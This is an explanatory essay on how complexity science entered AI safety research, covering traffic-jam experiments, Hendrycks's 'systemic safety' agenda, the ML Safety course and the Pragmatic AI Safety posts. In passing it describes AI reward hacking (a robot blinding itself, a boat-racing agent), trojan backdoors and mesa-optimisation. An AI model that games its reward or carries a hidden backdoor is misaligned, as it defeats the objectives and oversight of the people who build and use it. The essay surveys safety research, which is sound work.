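# How complexity science entered mainstream AI safety: systemic safety and multi-agent risk

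## What is complexity science, and how can one tell whether a field has adopted it?

Complexity science studies complex systems, which have many interacting parts and whose overall behaviour is hard to predict by studying the parts separately. Ecosystems, economies, insect colonies and road traffic are the usual examples. AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, has mostly studied one AI system at a time. Two bodies of work brought complexity ideas into the field. One grew around Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, and began with a 2021 research roadmap that made "systemic safety" one of its headings. The other comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems and published a long report on multi-agent risk in 2025. To judge how much either took from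 complexity science, we need to know what that science contains and decide what counts as adopting it.

### A traffic jam on a ring road

*Traffic jams without bottlenecks* (Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment with 22 cars on a 230-metre circular track. The track was flat and had no junctions or tunnels to slow anyone down. The drivers started at about 30 km/h with nearly even spacing, and their only instructions were to follow the car ahead safely and try to keep that speed. They managed this for a while, but small differences in the gaps grew, and about three minutes after the start five cars were stuck in a jam. Cars kept leaving the front of the jam while others joined the back, so the jam travelled backwards round the track at roughly 20 km/h, about the same speed as jams on real motorways.

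Most of the field's basic concepts are visible on that track. Emergence occurs when a whole has a property or behaviour that no single part has. The jam moved backwards although every car was driving forwards. In a feedback loop, a system's output returns as input and amplifies or dampens its behaviour. One driver's braking makes the next driver brake, and on a ring the disturbance eventually returns to the driver who started it. Non-linearity means that effects are out of proportion to causes, as when a slight wobble in spacing ends in a standstill. A network is the pattern of who interacts with whom, which is very simple here because each driver responds to one car.

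Adaptation means that the parts of a system, or the system as a whole, change how they behave in response to experience, as traders do after a crash. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell includes adaptation in her definition of a "complex adaptive system", along with simple rules and the lack of any central control. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017) adopts her definition. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) adds that the parts may also change their surroundings, which then affect the parts differently.

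The last concept is the phase transition, an abrupt change in a system's overall behaviour that follows from a small change in a parameter or in its structure. To look for one, many of the same researchers marked out a 314-metre circuit in the Nagoya Dome, a baseball stadium. *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013) reports sessions with between 10 and 40 cars. Traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars, and jams formed with 28 or more, so the critical density lay between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre. This is consistent with real expressways once one allows for the longer gaps that faster traffic needs. With 28 to 30 cars, the researchers saw both free-flowing and jammed traffic at the same density.

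On the first day, however, the drivers were extremely cautious, and the fluctuations in speed did not grow even as the number of cars rose to 40. The researchers kept only the warm-up sessions from that day and used the second day's data for everything else. This was reasonable, since the cautious drivers did not appear to be aiming for the target speed, but the first day's result suggests that the threshold depends on the drivers' habits as well as their number.

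### A field without an agreed border

People now regard a series of meetings held in Santa Fe in 1984 as the start of complexity science. The meetings brought together a group of scientists, many of them from Los Alamos National Laboratory, to discuss systems with many interacting parts. The word "complexity" does not occur in the initial notes, according to Kinney's review of *What Is a Complex System?*, a 2020 book by the philosopher James Ladyman and the physicist Karoline Wiesner.

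Researchers have never agreed on what a complex system is. In his survey *Complex Systems*, Newman (2011) says that no precise technical definition exists, but that most researchers would accept a working one: a system of many interacting parts whose collective behaviour goes beyond the sum of their individual behaviours. *What is a complex system?* (Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner, 2011) examines the features scientists usually associate with complexity and concludes that some are neither necessary nor sufficient and others are too vague to be useful in analysis. According to Kinney, Ladyman and Wiesner's later book describes three possible positions. Nihilists think the term covers a jumble of things and that scientists should stop using it as if it were well defined. Pragmatists think it picks out systems that can be studied with the same mathematical techniques but may have nothing deeper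 in common. Realists, including Ladyman and Wiesner, think nature itself divides into complex and non-complex systems. Kinney leans towards a fourth view, that complexity is a cluster concept with clear examples, such as a beehive, but no sharp boundary.

This dispute affects how one can tell whether AI safety has adopted complexity science. If the universe and a box of gas both count as complex systems, as they do in the 2020 book, then calling an AI model a complex system conveys very little. A more informative test is which of complexity science's quantities and tools a writer uses.

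Some of those quantities concern complexity itself. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019), in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, define the complexity of a behaviour as the length of its description. A system with N possible behaviours has complexity

C = log₂ N

so a light bulb that is either on or off has a complexity of one bit. (Where some behaviours are likelier than others, this is an upper bound.) The answer depends on the scale of the description. Listing the position of every molecule takes longer for a gas than for a human body with the same molecules, but at the scale of ordinary perception temperature and pressure describe the gas, while the human still takes a great deal of describing. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam then use the measure to sharpen an older rule, the Law of Requisite Variety: whatever has to respond differently to 100 situations, and has only ten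 possible actions, will fail. They add that the match has to hold at every scale at which the situations arise.

### The four main tools

Newman, quoting the physicist Doyne Farmer, describes the theory of complex systems as "not a novel, but a series of short stories". So his list of tools is long, and includes information theory and cellular automata. The tools that AI safety could most usefully borrow fall into four families.

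*Dynamical systems* theory takes in a starting state and equations for how the state changes from moment to moment. It gives out the path that the system follows, the states in which it can settle, and whether it returns to them after a disturbance. Sugiyama and colleagues used a mathematical model to estimate how many cars they needed for a jam. In the best-known model of this kind, the optimal velocity model, each driver has a target speed V(h) that depends on the gap h to the car ahead, and accelerates in proportion to the difference between that target and the actual speed v:

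dv/dt = a [V(h) − v]

The constant a measures how promptly drivers respond. Evenly spaced traffic solves these equations at any density, but on a long road it is stable against small disturbances only where V′(h) < a/2, meaning that the target speed changes gradually enough with the gap for drivers to keep up. Otherwise, small disturbances grow, and a jam can form without a bad driver or an obstacle.

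*Network models* start from a list of parts and the links between them. Researchers use them to study the pattern of links, for example to find which parts hold the network together. With a rule for transmission added, the models also show how far and how fast a disease or a failure spreads. Newman describes working out the topology first (who interacts with whom), then the dynamics (how each part behaves).

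An *agent-based model* is a computer simulation in which the researcher sets rules for each individual part, an environment and a starting arrangement, then runs the program and measures how the parts behave as a group. Repeated runs give a spread of outcomes. Researchers use these models when the parts differ too much to be described by simple equations. Because the researcher is free to choose the rules, the results are only as good as those choices.

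*Evolutionary game theory* takes in a table of payoffs, which lists what each strategy earns against each other strategy, and the share of the population that starts with each. Strategies that earn more than average spread. In the standard equation, the share xᵢ of strategy i changes as

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

where fᵢ is what that strategy currently earns and f̄ is the population's average. Out come the shares over time and the mixtures that newcomers cannot invade. Nobody in the model has to reason about anything. If tailgaters get home sooner and other drivers copy them, tailgating spreads, even when everybody would arrive earlier on a road without it.

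### Safety engineering is a different discipline

AI safety writers often cite complexity science alongside safety engineering, the discipline of preventing accidents in hazardous technologies such as aviation and nuclear power. The two are easy to confuse because reading lists mix them. Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024) has separate chapters on each, but for the complex-systems chapter he recommends Richard Cook's "How Complex Systems Fail" (1998), which belongs to safety engineering despite its title. Cook was an anaesthetist who wrote with patient safety in mind. His eighteen short observations include the claims that a catastrophe requires several failures at once and that naming a single root cause afterwards is a mistake.

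The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the pessimistic version of this idea. In his theory of normal accidents, as Hendrycks presents it, accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however good the management. A complex system has so many interactions among its components that nobody can foresee all the ways they might fail. Tight coupling means that trouble in one component quickly reaches others. Safety devices can backfire in such systems, because a backup adds another component that can interact with the rest, and two monitors may give an operator contradictory instructions. Perrow's critics point to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which run hazardous operations with few accidents. Some of these organisations have had multiple near misses, which Perrow's side attributes to luck and his critics take as proof that the precautions work. Hendrycks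 calls the debate unsettled.

The Swiss cheese model is more encouraging. Each defence is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only when holes in every slice line up. Hendrycks suggests that in many cases one more layer removes about 90% of the remaining risk. Three such layers would let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one threat in a thousand. This multiplication holds only if the layers fail independently. Three filters that run on the same underlying AI model may all miss the same attack, in which case they protect little better than one filter would. Failures that share a cause in this way are called correlated failures. Hendrycks also warns that safety engineers now largely regard the Swiss cheese model as too simple, because it represents an accident as a chain of events.

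Explaining accidents as chains of failures misses cases like the Mars Polar Lander, in which every component did what its designers intended. In 1999 the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, sensors in the legs registered the movement as a landing, and the software switched off the thrusters while the craft was still in the air. The engineer Nancy Leveson built an accident model for such cases, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a failure of control across a whole organisation. Each level of the organisation is supposed to impose safety constraints on the level below. An analyst asks who enforces each constraint, how enforcement might decay (staff under competitive pressure skip checks, nothing happens, and they skip more), what operators need to know about the process, and what outside pressures the people in charge face.

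STAMP comes closest to complexity science. Hendrycks describes it as based on insights from the study of complex systems, and it treats safety as an emergent property. But a STAMP analysis yields constraints and responsibilities for a particular operation, whereas the traffic models yield a density at which smooth flow breaks down on any road of a certain kind. Perrow's theory sorts technologies by their complexity and coupling, but it has no equation for the point at which a plant becomes too complex to run. An AI safety paper that cites Perrow or uses the Swiss cheese model of layered defences draws on safety engineering. To count as drawing on complexity science too, it must use the concepts and tools above in its argument.

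### The problem list of 2016

The AI safety research that these ideas later entered had a different focus. Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley set out a list of problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) still called the list a "landmark". The 2016 paper was about accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from a machine learning system when its designers specify the wrong objective, are not careful enough about the learning process or make other implementation errors.

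A fictional office-cleaning robot illustrates all five problems. If its designer gave it the wrong objective, it might knock over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster (negative side effects), or switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). If the objective is right but impractical to check often, the robot has to work out with little help that it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones (scalable oversight). Problems can also arise from how the robot learns. It might experiment by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration), or carry habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (robustness to distributional shift).

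None of these examples involves a failure caused by a second AI system. Other agents come up briefly, in one possible approach to side effects. Amodei and colleagues point out that a side effect matters when it harms someone else's interests, and suggest that a machine might learn to model those interests. The technique they cite has one agent and one human working together.

The group kept the frame narrow because it wanted problems that were ready for experiments. When Google announced the paper, Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wrote that public discussion of AI risk had been "very hypothetical and speculative". A single agent with a reward function can be tested in a simulator. Researchers later built a suite of simulated test environments, the AI Safety Gridworlds; in one of its tasks, an agent has to get from one place to another without putting its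 surroundings into an irreversible state. The paper named security, fairness, economics and policy as other work that deserved support, but did not cover them. Although one paper does not represent a whole field, however often it is cited, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses it as the point of comparison and credits Hendrycks and colleagues with later widening "safety" to monitoring and systemic effects.

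The paper also shows how a keyword search for complexity science can mislead. Its definition of an accident contains the word "emerge", and its predictions include "more complex agents and environments". The search would count both, but here "emerge" means "arise" and "complex" means "complicated".

### Four levels of uptake

A better test is how an idea is used, both in the text and afterwards. Uptake can occur at four levels: vocabulary, where a writer mentions a term; argument, where the idea supports a conclusion; method, where researchers apply models or measurements from complexity science; and decision, where somebody changes a test, a grant or a rule because of the idea. The example below, including its numbers, is invented and concerns AI agents that buy stock for shops.

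| Level | The sentence about feedback loops |
| --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | "Purchasing agents operate in a complex environment full of feedback loops." |
| Argument | "Each agent reads the others' orders as a sign of shortage and orders more, so a test of one agent alone will miss the runs on stock that a hundred can cause." |
| Method | "We simulated 200 agents that respond to one another's orders, and runs on stock began once more than 60 of them checked supplies every minute." |
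| Decision | "Because of that simulation, the marketplace now makes every agent wait ten minutes between orders." |

The top two rows can be told apart by deleting the feedback loops from each example. The first sentence loses nothing without "full of feedback loops", but the second no longer explains why testing one agent would be inadequate. A text can belong to both levels. For example, Hendrycks promises that the textbook's complex-systems chapter will help explain why the goals of AI systems are hard to control, then immediately introduces it as a source of "useful vocabulary".

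A sign that a field has adopted the methods of complexity science is a result that could have come out differently. The ring-road experiment meets that standard because the model predicted that 22 cars would jam, and the drivers might have kept circling smoothly. A diagram with arrows in a loop does not meet it, nor does a simulation whose rules already contain its conclusion. A good argument is worth more than such a simulation, so the levels measure how far a field has taken up an idea in practice, and are weak evidence of whether the idea is correct. An idea can also reach one level without reaching the others, since a regulator may act on an argument that nobody has modelled, and a careful model may change nothing.

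Decisions are the hardest to trace because funders and regulators rarely act for a single reason. A rule that appears a year after a report may not have been influenced by it. Good evidence would be a document that gives the idea as a reason, or a rule that makes little sense without the idea. The ten-minute wait is such a rule, since its obvious use is to slow the agents' reactions to one another and it does not improve an agent's judgement about what to buy.

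## What did "systemic safety" mean in machine learning safety research and courses?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) used "systemic safety" to mean machine learning (ML) tools that would protect AI systems from hackers and help the people in charge of those systems make better decisions. Although the term sounds like it comes from complexity science, the paper puts most of its ideas about feedback and self-organisation under other headings.

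The paper was by Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini at Google and John Schulman at OpenAI. Steinhardt and Schulman had also worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 list of problems illustrated with a cleaning robot. The group presented the new paper as a revision and expansion of that list, with five years of hindsight.

### The four problems

The first problem is robustness, which means that a system keeps working in extreme conditions or under attack. A self-driving car may meet a stop sign that is tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and it should ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each case is rare, but a single mistake can kill someone. As for attacks, Hendrycks and colleagues warned against too much focus on one simplified version of the problem, in which the attacker may alter an input x only slightly, so that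 the altered input x′ satisfies

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

for some small ε. Someone who writes malware has no reason to respect that limit, since the program only has to get past the detector.

Monitoring covers the tools that help people notice when something is wrong. An anomaly detector warns operators about unfamiliar events or misuse, but it must not raise so many false alarms that they stop paying attention. Calibration helps them judge how far to trust a model. When a well-calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Monitoring also includes searching for hidden behaviour. For example, an attacker might have trained a door's face-recognition system to work normally but let in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.

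Alignment researchers try to give AI systems objectives that reflect human values. This is difficult partly because designers usually have to use a measurable stand-in for what they want. In a boat-racing game, an AI agent earned a high score while going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.

The fourth problem concerns the settings where people use ML systems. Hendrycks and colleagues drew all four problems as slices in a Swiss cheese model, which they called highly simplified. They also wanted anomaly detectors to catch models that game their objectives, spot suspicious network activity and trigger fail-safes. If the same detector did all three jobs, its blind spots would be holes in several slices at once, which is a reason to distrust the drawing.

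### From "external" to "systemic"

When the paper came out in autumn 2021, its fourth heading was "External Safety". The group later changed this to "Systemic Safety" and did not explain why in the paper. The description barely changed, from "risks to how ML systems are handled" to "broader contextual risks to how ML systems are handled". "External" was arguably the more accurate name, because hackers and political crises are outside the ML system. "Systemic" is only a label here, since the first version's heading served the same purpose without it.

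The reasoning behind systemic safety is that an ML system is more likely to fail, or to end up serving the wrong purpose, if its surroundings are insecure or turbulent. Hendrycks and colleagues gave two examples.

The first was cybersecurity. ML systems run alongside ordinary software, so an attacker who breaks into that software may gain control of the ML system too. Some models may also be too dangerous to circulate, and their owners will need to keep them on secure computers. A model trained to hack could also let people without special skills carry out attacks. The group proposed ML programs that detect intruders, look for flaws in code, recognise disguised malware and eventually write security patches. Other programs would predict the next phase of an attack, and researchers could score these warnings by how early they came and how often they were right.

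The second example was decision-making, which the group admitted was speculative. Nuclear weapons were a dependable technology during the Cold War, yet misunderstandings and political turmoil brought the world close to catastrophe several times. The group proposed helping leaders with forecasts from an ML system, which would process large amounts of news and data and assign probabilities to events over the coming months or years. Researchers could test it on important past events, provided that the model had access only to data from before each event, since it might otherwise reproduce the known outcome. A companion system would suggest questions leaders had not thought to ask, and supply base rates and similar cases from history. The group warned that leaders might rely on such tools too much or take greater risks because of them.

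These projects are motivated by concern for the wider system, but they are ordinary ML projects in which a program learns from data and researchers score its predictions. The Cold War example would have suited a dynamical model, because one side's alert can alarm the other, whose response then seems to justify the first alert. Better forecasts might well calm such an exchange by making each side react less sharply. But the group didn't propose a model of the exchange, so it had no way to find out how good the forecasts would have to be.

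They said they kept the scope narrow because they expected most of their readers to be technical ML researchers, so they concentrated on problems those readers could study by experiment. They acknowledged that technical solutions have limits and that safe deployment would also need policy and governance. Their definition of the field also restricted it to ML research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial. We might learn more about an insecure environment from a network model of how one software flaw spreads from company to company than from another malware detector, but building that model would not be ML research.

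This choice seems reasonable for a paper that had to persuade ML researchers to take up safety, but it also made the fourth problem look less central than the others. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), which previewed the paper for a wider audience that October, discussed only robustness, monitoring and alignment.

### Complexity ideas under the other headings

The paper's introduction says that ML systems often show properties of self-organising systems, such as capabilities that emerge spontaneously. The passage argues that older safety practices will not be enough. Engineers found that safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to software, and Hendrycks and colleagues expected software methods to fail on ML in the same way. Self-organisation supports this a little, since nobody can check a capability against the design if nobody designed it. But the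 passage also points out that programmers do not write an ML system's rules, cannot divide it into modules and cannot fix it with a short patch. These reasons would support the conclusion without self-organisation, so the paper uses the idea partly as vocabulary and partly as argument.

Feedback loops matter more to the discussion of robustness. The group mentioned the 2010 flash crash, in which automated traders set off a feedback loop. It then predicted that future ML systems would face more extreme events than today's do, because their environments would be larger and more connected, with more feedback loops. The prediction would have little support without connection and feedback, so these ideas are part of the passage's argument.

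It also led the group to suggest building environments in which a system's outputs change its surroundings, and so change what it has to deal with later. In a standard image test, by contrast, a model's answer to one picture has no effect on the next. The group also wanted some environments to include random shocks that permanently alter what follows. Researchers could use such environments to measure how strong the feedback has to be before a system that passes every ordinary test begins to fail. That would be a method from complexity science, but in the paper it remained a suggestion.

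Hendrycks and colleagues discussed emergence under monitoring. As the models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family grew, they became able to do arithmetic without being explicitly trained to. Another model's test results rose suddenly from chance to perfect while its error on the training data stayed level. This jump resembles a phase transition, although the group did not call it one or offer an equation for where it should occur. They recommended scanning models for dangerous capabilities and trying to extrapolate from smaller models to larger ones. On backdoors, they noted that many developers build on the same underlying model. An attacker who compromises that model may compromise every product that depends on it, which is a correlated failure, though the group did not use the term.

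The alignment section draws on *Systemantics*, John Gall's 1977 book on how systems fail. Gall's maxim was that "intrasystem goals come first". A system with a large objective divides it into smaller goals and creates subsystems to pursue them, and the smaller goals may then guide its behaviour in place of the original one. For example, a sales department may chase its quarterly target even when this harms the company. For ML, this means an AI system may not pursue the objective its designers wrote down, even if they wrote down the right one.

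This argument has substance because it explains how misalignment could arise, but the group's remedies make little use of it. The group recommended training agents to behave morally as well as to seek rewards, and building environments to test how an agent handles ethical dilemmas. Neither involves looking for the subsystems or checking what they pursue.

### Seven units and one without homework

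Hendrycks then spent eight months developing a course, Introduction to ML Safety, which the Center for AI Safety put online in 2022. The course team described its contents in *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*.

| Unit | Lectures | Assignments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background | Introduction; deep learning review | One written, one programming |
| Hazard analysis | Risk decomposition; accident models; black swans | One written |
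| Robustness | Adversarial robustness; black swan robustness | One written, one programming |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection; interpretable uncertainty; transparency; trojans; emergent behaviour | One written, two programming |
| Alignment | Honest models; power aversion (forthcoming); machine ethics | One written, one programming |
| Systemic safety | Improved decision-making; cyberdefence; cooperative AI | None listed |
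| Existential risk | Overview; possible hazards; balance between safety and capabilities; human–AI coevolution (forthcoming); conclusion | One written reflection |

("Black swans" are extreme events without precedent, and "trojans" are the hidden backdoors described above.)

The course team described the systemic safety unit as a way to improve "sociotechnical factors" such as decision-making and safety culture, though none of its three lectures is about safety culture. Two cover topics from the 2021 paper. The third, on cooperative AI, is new, although Hendrycks and colleagues had mentioned in 2021 that ML for cooperation might one day belong under systemic safety. The team included it because aligning each AI system separately may not be enough to produce good outcomes when there are many of them. This argument comes from complexity science, and the lecture was the first topic under the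 label to deal with how AI systems affect one another.

The course taught most of its systems thinking in a different unit, hazard analysis, where students compared models of how accidents happen. The team chose this material, which is mostly safety engineering, because its lessons had proved useful across many industries.

The hazard analysis unit also divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, which *Summary of ML Safety Course* explains with the example of flu. Hazard is how common and severe the flu is, exposure is how often a person meets possible carriers, and vulnerability is whatever makes that person more likely to suffer, such as old age. Alignment reduces hazard, monitoring reduces exposure and robustness reduces vulnerability. Systemic safety fits this scheme only loosely, because it reduces risk in general and has no factor of its own. This makes it a place for useful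 work that does not fit elsewhere. The opening slide, as quoted in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, defines systemic safety research as reducing "broader contextual and systemic risks", which does little to clarify the term.

The Center kept the 2021 paper's narrow scope. It wanted to reach ML researchers who might be sceptical about existential risk, and it left out any area that did not yet have an experimental ML component. An agent-based simulation of a market with simple programmed traders would probably not have qualified.

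The label reached students through repeated runs of the course. *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* advertised an eight-week online version from 20 February to 21 April 2023. *Intro to ML Safety virtual program*, the notice for a session from 12 June to 14 August, listed systemic safety among the field's foundational concepts, alongside robustness, monitoring and alignment. The 2021 roadmap therefore influenced what the Center chose to teach. But the Center adopted a list of research areas, and that decision is not evidence that complexity science had persuaded anybody.

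### The textbook reverses the direction of danger

In 2021, the main concern of systemic safety was that dangerous surroundings would cause an ML system to fail. Section 3.5 of Hendrycks's textbook, "Systemic Safety", is instead mainly about protecting society from AI. Hendrycks introduces systemic safety as the use of AI to defend against the risks that AI poses, and connects it with "defensive accelerationism", the idea that people should focus on developing technologies that protect society.

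The cybersecurity part changes least. Hendrycks repeats most of the proposals from 2021, but now illustrates the danger with that year's ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline, which caused petrol shortages in parts of the eastern United States for several days. He no longer discusses the threat to ML systems themselves.

Hendrycks adds biosecurity. AI might make it easier to engineer a pandemic, but it could also help detect an outbreak early, for instance by analysing genetic material in wastewater. Companies that make DNA to order could use AI to screen for dangerous sequences, and researchers could use it to develop vaccines faster. He also adds tools against misinformation, such as automatic fact-checking and watermarks for AI-generated content, and keeps forecasting as part of this effort to improve the "information environment".

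He then points out that physical measures could help even more than AI tools. Better ventilation, germicidal ultraviolet lamps and stocks of masks would all slow a pandemic. This is sensible advice, but these measures don't use ML, which had defined the category in 2021. By this point "systemic safety" means something close to "making society more resilient".

In the next section of the book, Hendrycks says that work that improves AI's general skills, such as reasoning and planning, can increase the danger from AI even as it removes a particular hazard, so he asks researchers to measure both effects. He does not apply this point to the AI tools, but it applies to some of them. A system that can forecast wars and epidemics probably needs a lot of general reasoning ability. A program that finds flaws in code so that someone can fix them is also useful to an attacker. The 2021 paper had advised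 security researchers to choose clearly defensive techniques. Intrusion detection meets that standard more easily than searching for flaws, but the paper and the book recommend both.

Cooperative AI is no longer in the section. Hendrycks covers cooperation in a later chapter, using game theory, and gives complex systems a separate chapter. Systemic safety is in the chapter called "Single-Agent Safety". That title doesn't fit well with the summary on the book website's *Systemic Safety* page, which begins by saying that safety research is also about how AI systems interact with the rest of the world.

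### Other meanings of the name

Other writers have used the phrase for kinds of harm. *Systemic Safety*, part of an online textbook from the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, covers topics such as biases that AI amplifies, dictators who use AI to stay in power permanently, the effects of mass unemployment on mental health, and people's gradual loss of influence over decisions. None of these requires a hacker or a political crisis. CeSIA offers some considerations but says there are no clear solutions, whereas Hendrycks's category consists almost entirely of proposed solutions.

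The looser meaning may explain why *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* credits Hendrycks and colleagues with extending "safety" to systemic effects. This describes their motive fairly but somewhat overstates the scope of the research they proposed, which was about malware and forecasts.

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) lists economic disruption, responsible deployment, geopolitics and governance as four separate problems, alongside alignment and the assurance of performance, without using a catch-all heading. Its list was for everyone concerned with AI, so it did not need to fit the social questions into an ML research programme.

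The "Societal Resilience" section of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) covers monitoring of the AI ecosystem, responses to incidents, and infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents includes "Multi-Agent Stability" as a separate principle. Both subjects could have gone into the systemic safety unit of the Center for AI Safety's course.

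## What did complex systems contribute to the argument for how to do safety research?

In 2021 Hendrycks and his colleagues used complexity ideas mostly to describe AI systems, and a year later he and Thomas Woodside used them to advise the people who study those systems. *Pragmatic AI Safety* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022), a sequence of five forum posts, recommended borrowing the working habits of machine learning research, avoiding work done in the name of safety that makes AI more capable, and attending to incentives and safety culture as well as technology. The third post, "Complex Systems for AI Safety", argued for the last recommendation. It criticised a question that safety researchers often asked about a project: how does this directly reduce the risk of catastrophe? Woodside and Hendrycks thought the question was well meant but favoured projects with a short causal story and filtered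 out those that help indirectly.

Their argument has four steps:

1. The AI research community is a complex system, and so are the organisations that run AI systems and the deep learning models themselves.
2. Nobody can understand a complex system by studying its parts separately, and the parts depend on one another too much for most statistics to work.
3. Indirect and diffuse causes, such as an organisation's attitude to safety, therefore matter a great deal.
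4. The safety community should therefore work on many contributing factors at once, even if one of them looks best.

### Complex systems, parts and statistics

Woodside and Hendrycks defined complex systems in the usual way, by interaction and emergence. A community of researchers who copy, review and compete with one another surely qualifies, but so do power grids, cells and the weather, which they also listed. Because the class is so broad, belonging to it establishes little, and the argument depends on what they inferred from it.

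Woodside and Hendrycks took most of their lessons from *The Systems Bible*, a later edition of John Gall's *Systemantics*. One of Gall's maxims is that every complex system that works evolved from a simple system that worked, so researchers should start by making today's simpler models safe. Another is that enlarging a small system produces one that behaves differently, so a model that is safe when small may not stay safe as it grows. To reconcile these maxims, Woodside and Hendrycks recommended careful scaling. A developer following that advice would need some idea of the size at which behaviour changes, which can't be worked out from a maxim.

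Woodside and Hendrycks also claimed that complex systems theory predicts problems in AI safety as well as explaining them. Gall had warned that the parts of a system pursue their own goals, decades before AI researchers worried about "mesa-optimisation", in which training produces a model with an internal objective its designers did not choose. Gall deserves some credit for this, but Woodside and Hendrycks chose his maxims already knowing which AI problems they wanted to match. A fairer test would be to write down what his other maxims imply about AI and see whether those predictions come true.

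The step about parts and statistics is the weakest. One commenter said it was simply wrong, because people can break a nonlinear system into parts if they do not insist on joining them with linear equations. Epidemiologists do this when they model an outbreak. The standard model of the traffic experiments does it too, with one equation per driver, and still produces a jam that no driver intended. Woodside and Hendrycks added that even studying how parts interact in pairs would not capture a system's full complexity. That may be true of a language model, but on the ring road each driver responds only to the car ahead.

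Woodside and Hendrycks's own examples also rely on statistics. Richer countries have lower child mortality, although nobody can credit a particular child's survival to national wealth. Smoking causes cancer, although not in every smoker. They acknowledged that statistics can establish such links, but argued that they can't do so for AI catastrophes, because nobody can run a randomised trial and an existential catastrophe would be the last thing anyone observed. This is a good reason, but it has nothing to do with interacting parts, since it would apply equally to a simple machine capable of destroying the world.

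### Indirect causes

If researchers cannot measure what prevents AI catastrophes, they can look for factors that have affected safety elsewhere. Woodside and Hendrycks compiled fourteen from the work of Perrow, Leveson and other researchers who study hazardous technology. The list includes regulation, pressure to deliver quickly, the size of the safety team, and the alarm fatigue that false warnings cause. They gave most attention to safety culture, which Leveson considers the most important factor to fix. This reasoning is sensible, but it draws on the record of safety engineering and does not depend on seeing AI companies as complex systems.

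The commenter who defended reductionism had hoped for a stability analysis of AI architectures, and complained that the post itself treated the research community linearly, by splitting it into bulleted lists of separate considerations. The complaint is fair, because some of the fourteen factors must affect one another (a company under pressure to deliver will probably shrink its safety team), and a model of those effects might show where an intervention would do the most good. Another reader suggested modelling AI governance this way, including races between developers. Woodside and Hendrycks used ideas from complex systems in their argument, but the post contains no equation, simulation or measurement.

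Another commenter doubted that the lessons would transfer. A company that adopts a safety culture may lose ground to a rival that does not, and it is unclear who would make both adopt one. Engineers in other industries also learned from their accidents, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it. Woodside and Hendrycks listed competitive pressure among their factors, but listing it does not explain how to relieve it. The objection about learning from accidents is weaker, because people can learn from small accidents and near misses before a catastrophe.

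Woodside and Hendrycks conceded that under their approach, researchers no longer have to connect a project directly to catastrophe and so may drift into work that has little to do with it. They proposed that people motivated by existential risk maintain the field and check that its research stays relevant. This relies heavily on those people's judgement, particularly as the post gives them no way to measure an indirect benefit.

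### Should effort be spread out?

Woodside and Hendrycks compared research to investment, where putting everything into the option with the highest expected return means losing everything if it fails. A commenter on the Alignment Forum replied that investors diversify because they will give up some return to reduce variance, but people trying to prevent extinction should only want the largest expected reduction in risk. Whether diversification achieves that depends on how much each additional researcher contributes. Concentrating on the approach most likely to succeed could be right if a field needs many people before it makes any progress, or if a safety technique is useless until it is fully mature. The commenter still leaned towards a varied portfolio because of what people would learn from it.

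The post also contains an argument from multiplication. In a complex system, Woodside and Hendrycks wrote, many safety factors multiply, so working on only one of them amounts to setting the rest to zero. To see what this assumes, suppose that safety S is the product of technical safeguards and safety culture, and that the community has ten units of effort to divide between them:

S = (t₀ + t)(c₀ + c), where t + c = 10

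Here t₀ and c₀ are the levels of safeguards and culture before anyone makes an effort. If both are zero, an even split gives 5 × 5 = 25, and putting everything into one factor gives 10 × 0 = 0. This is the case Woodside and Hendrycks had in mind. But a factor that safety researchers ignore is rarely at zero. If culture is already at 10 and safeguards are at zero, putting everything into safeguards gives 10 × 10 = 100, while an even split gives 5 × 15 = 75.

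Multiplying dangers together can reverse the advice. Suppose that risk is hazard times exposure, that both start at 10, and that each unit of effort removes one point from either. Splitting ten units evenly leaves a risk of 5 × 5 = 25, whereas putting all ten into reducing the hazard brings the risk to zero. These numbers are invented, but they show that the best way to divide effort depends on the starting levels and on what effort achieves, neither of which Woodside and Hendrycks estimated.

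Ordinary uncertainty gives a better reason to diversify, and the argument doesn't require feedback loops or emergence. Nobody knows which approach will work, one more researcher usually helps a neglected problem more than a crowded one, and trying several approaches helps people find out which deserve more support. Woodside and Hendrycks made this argument too, pointing out that a varied portfolio lets the community act before it has settled big questions, such as whether AI will improve gradually or suddenly.

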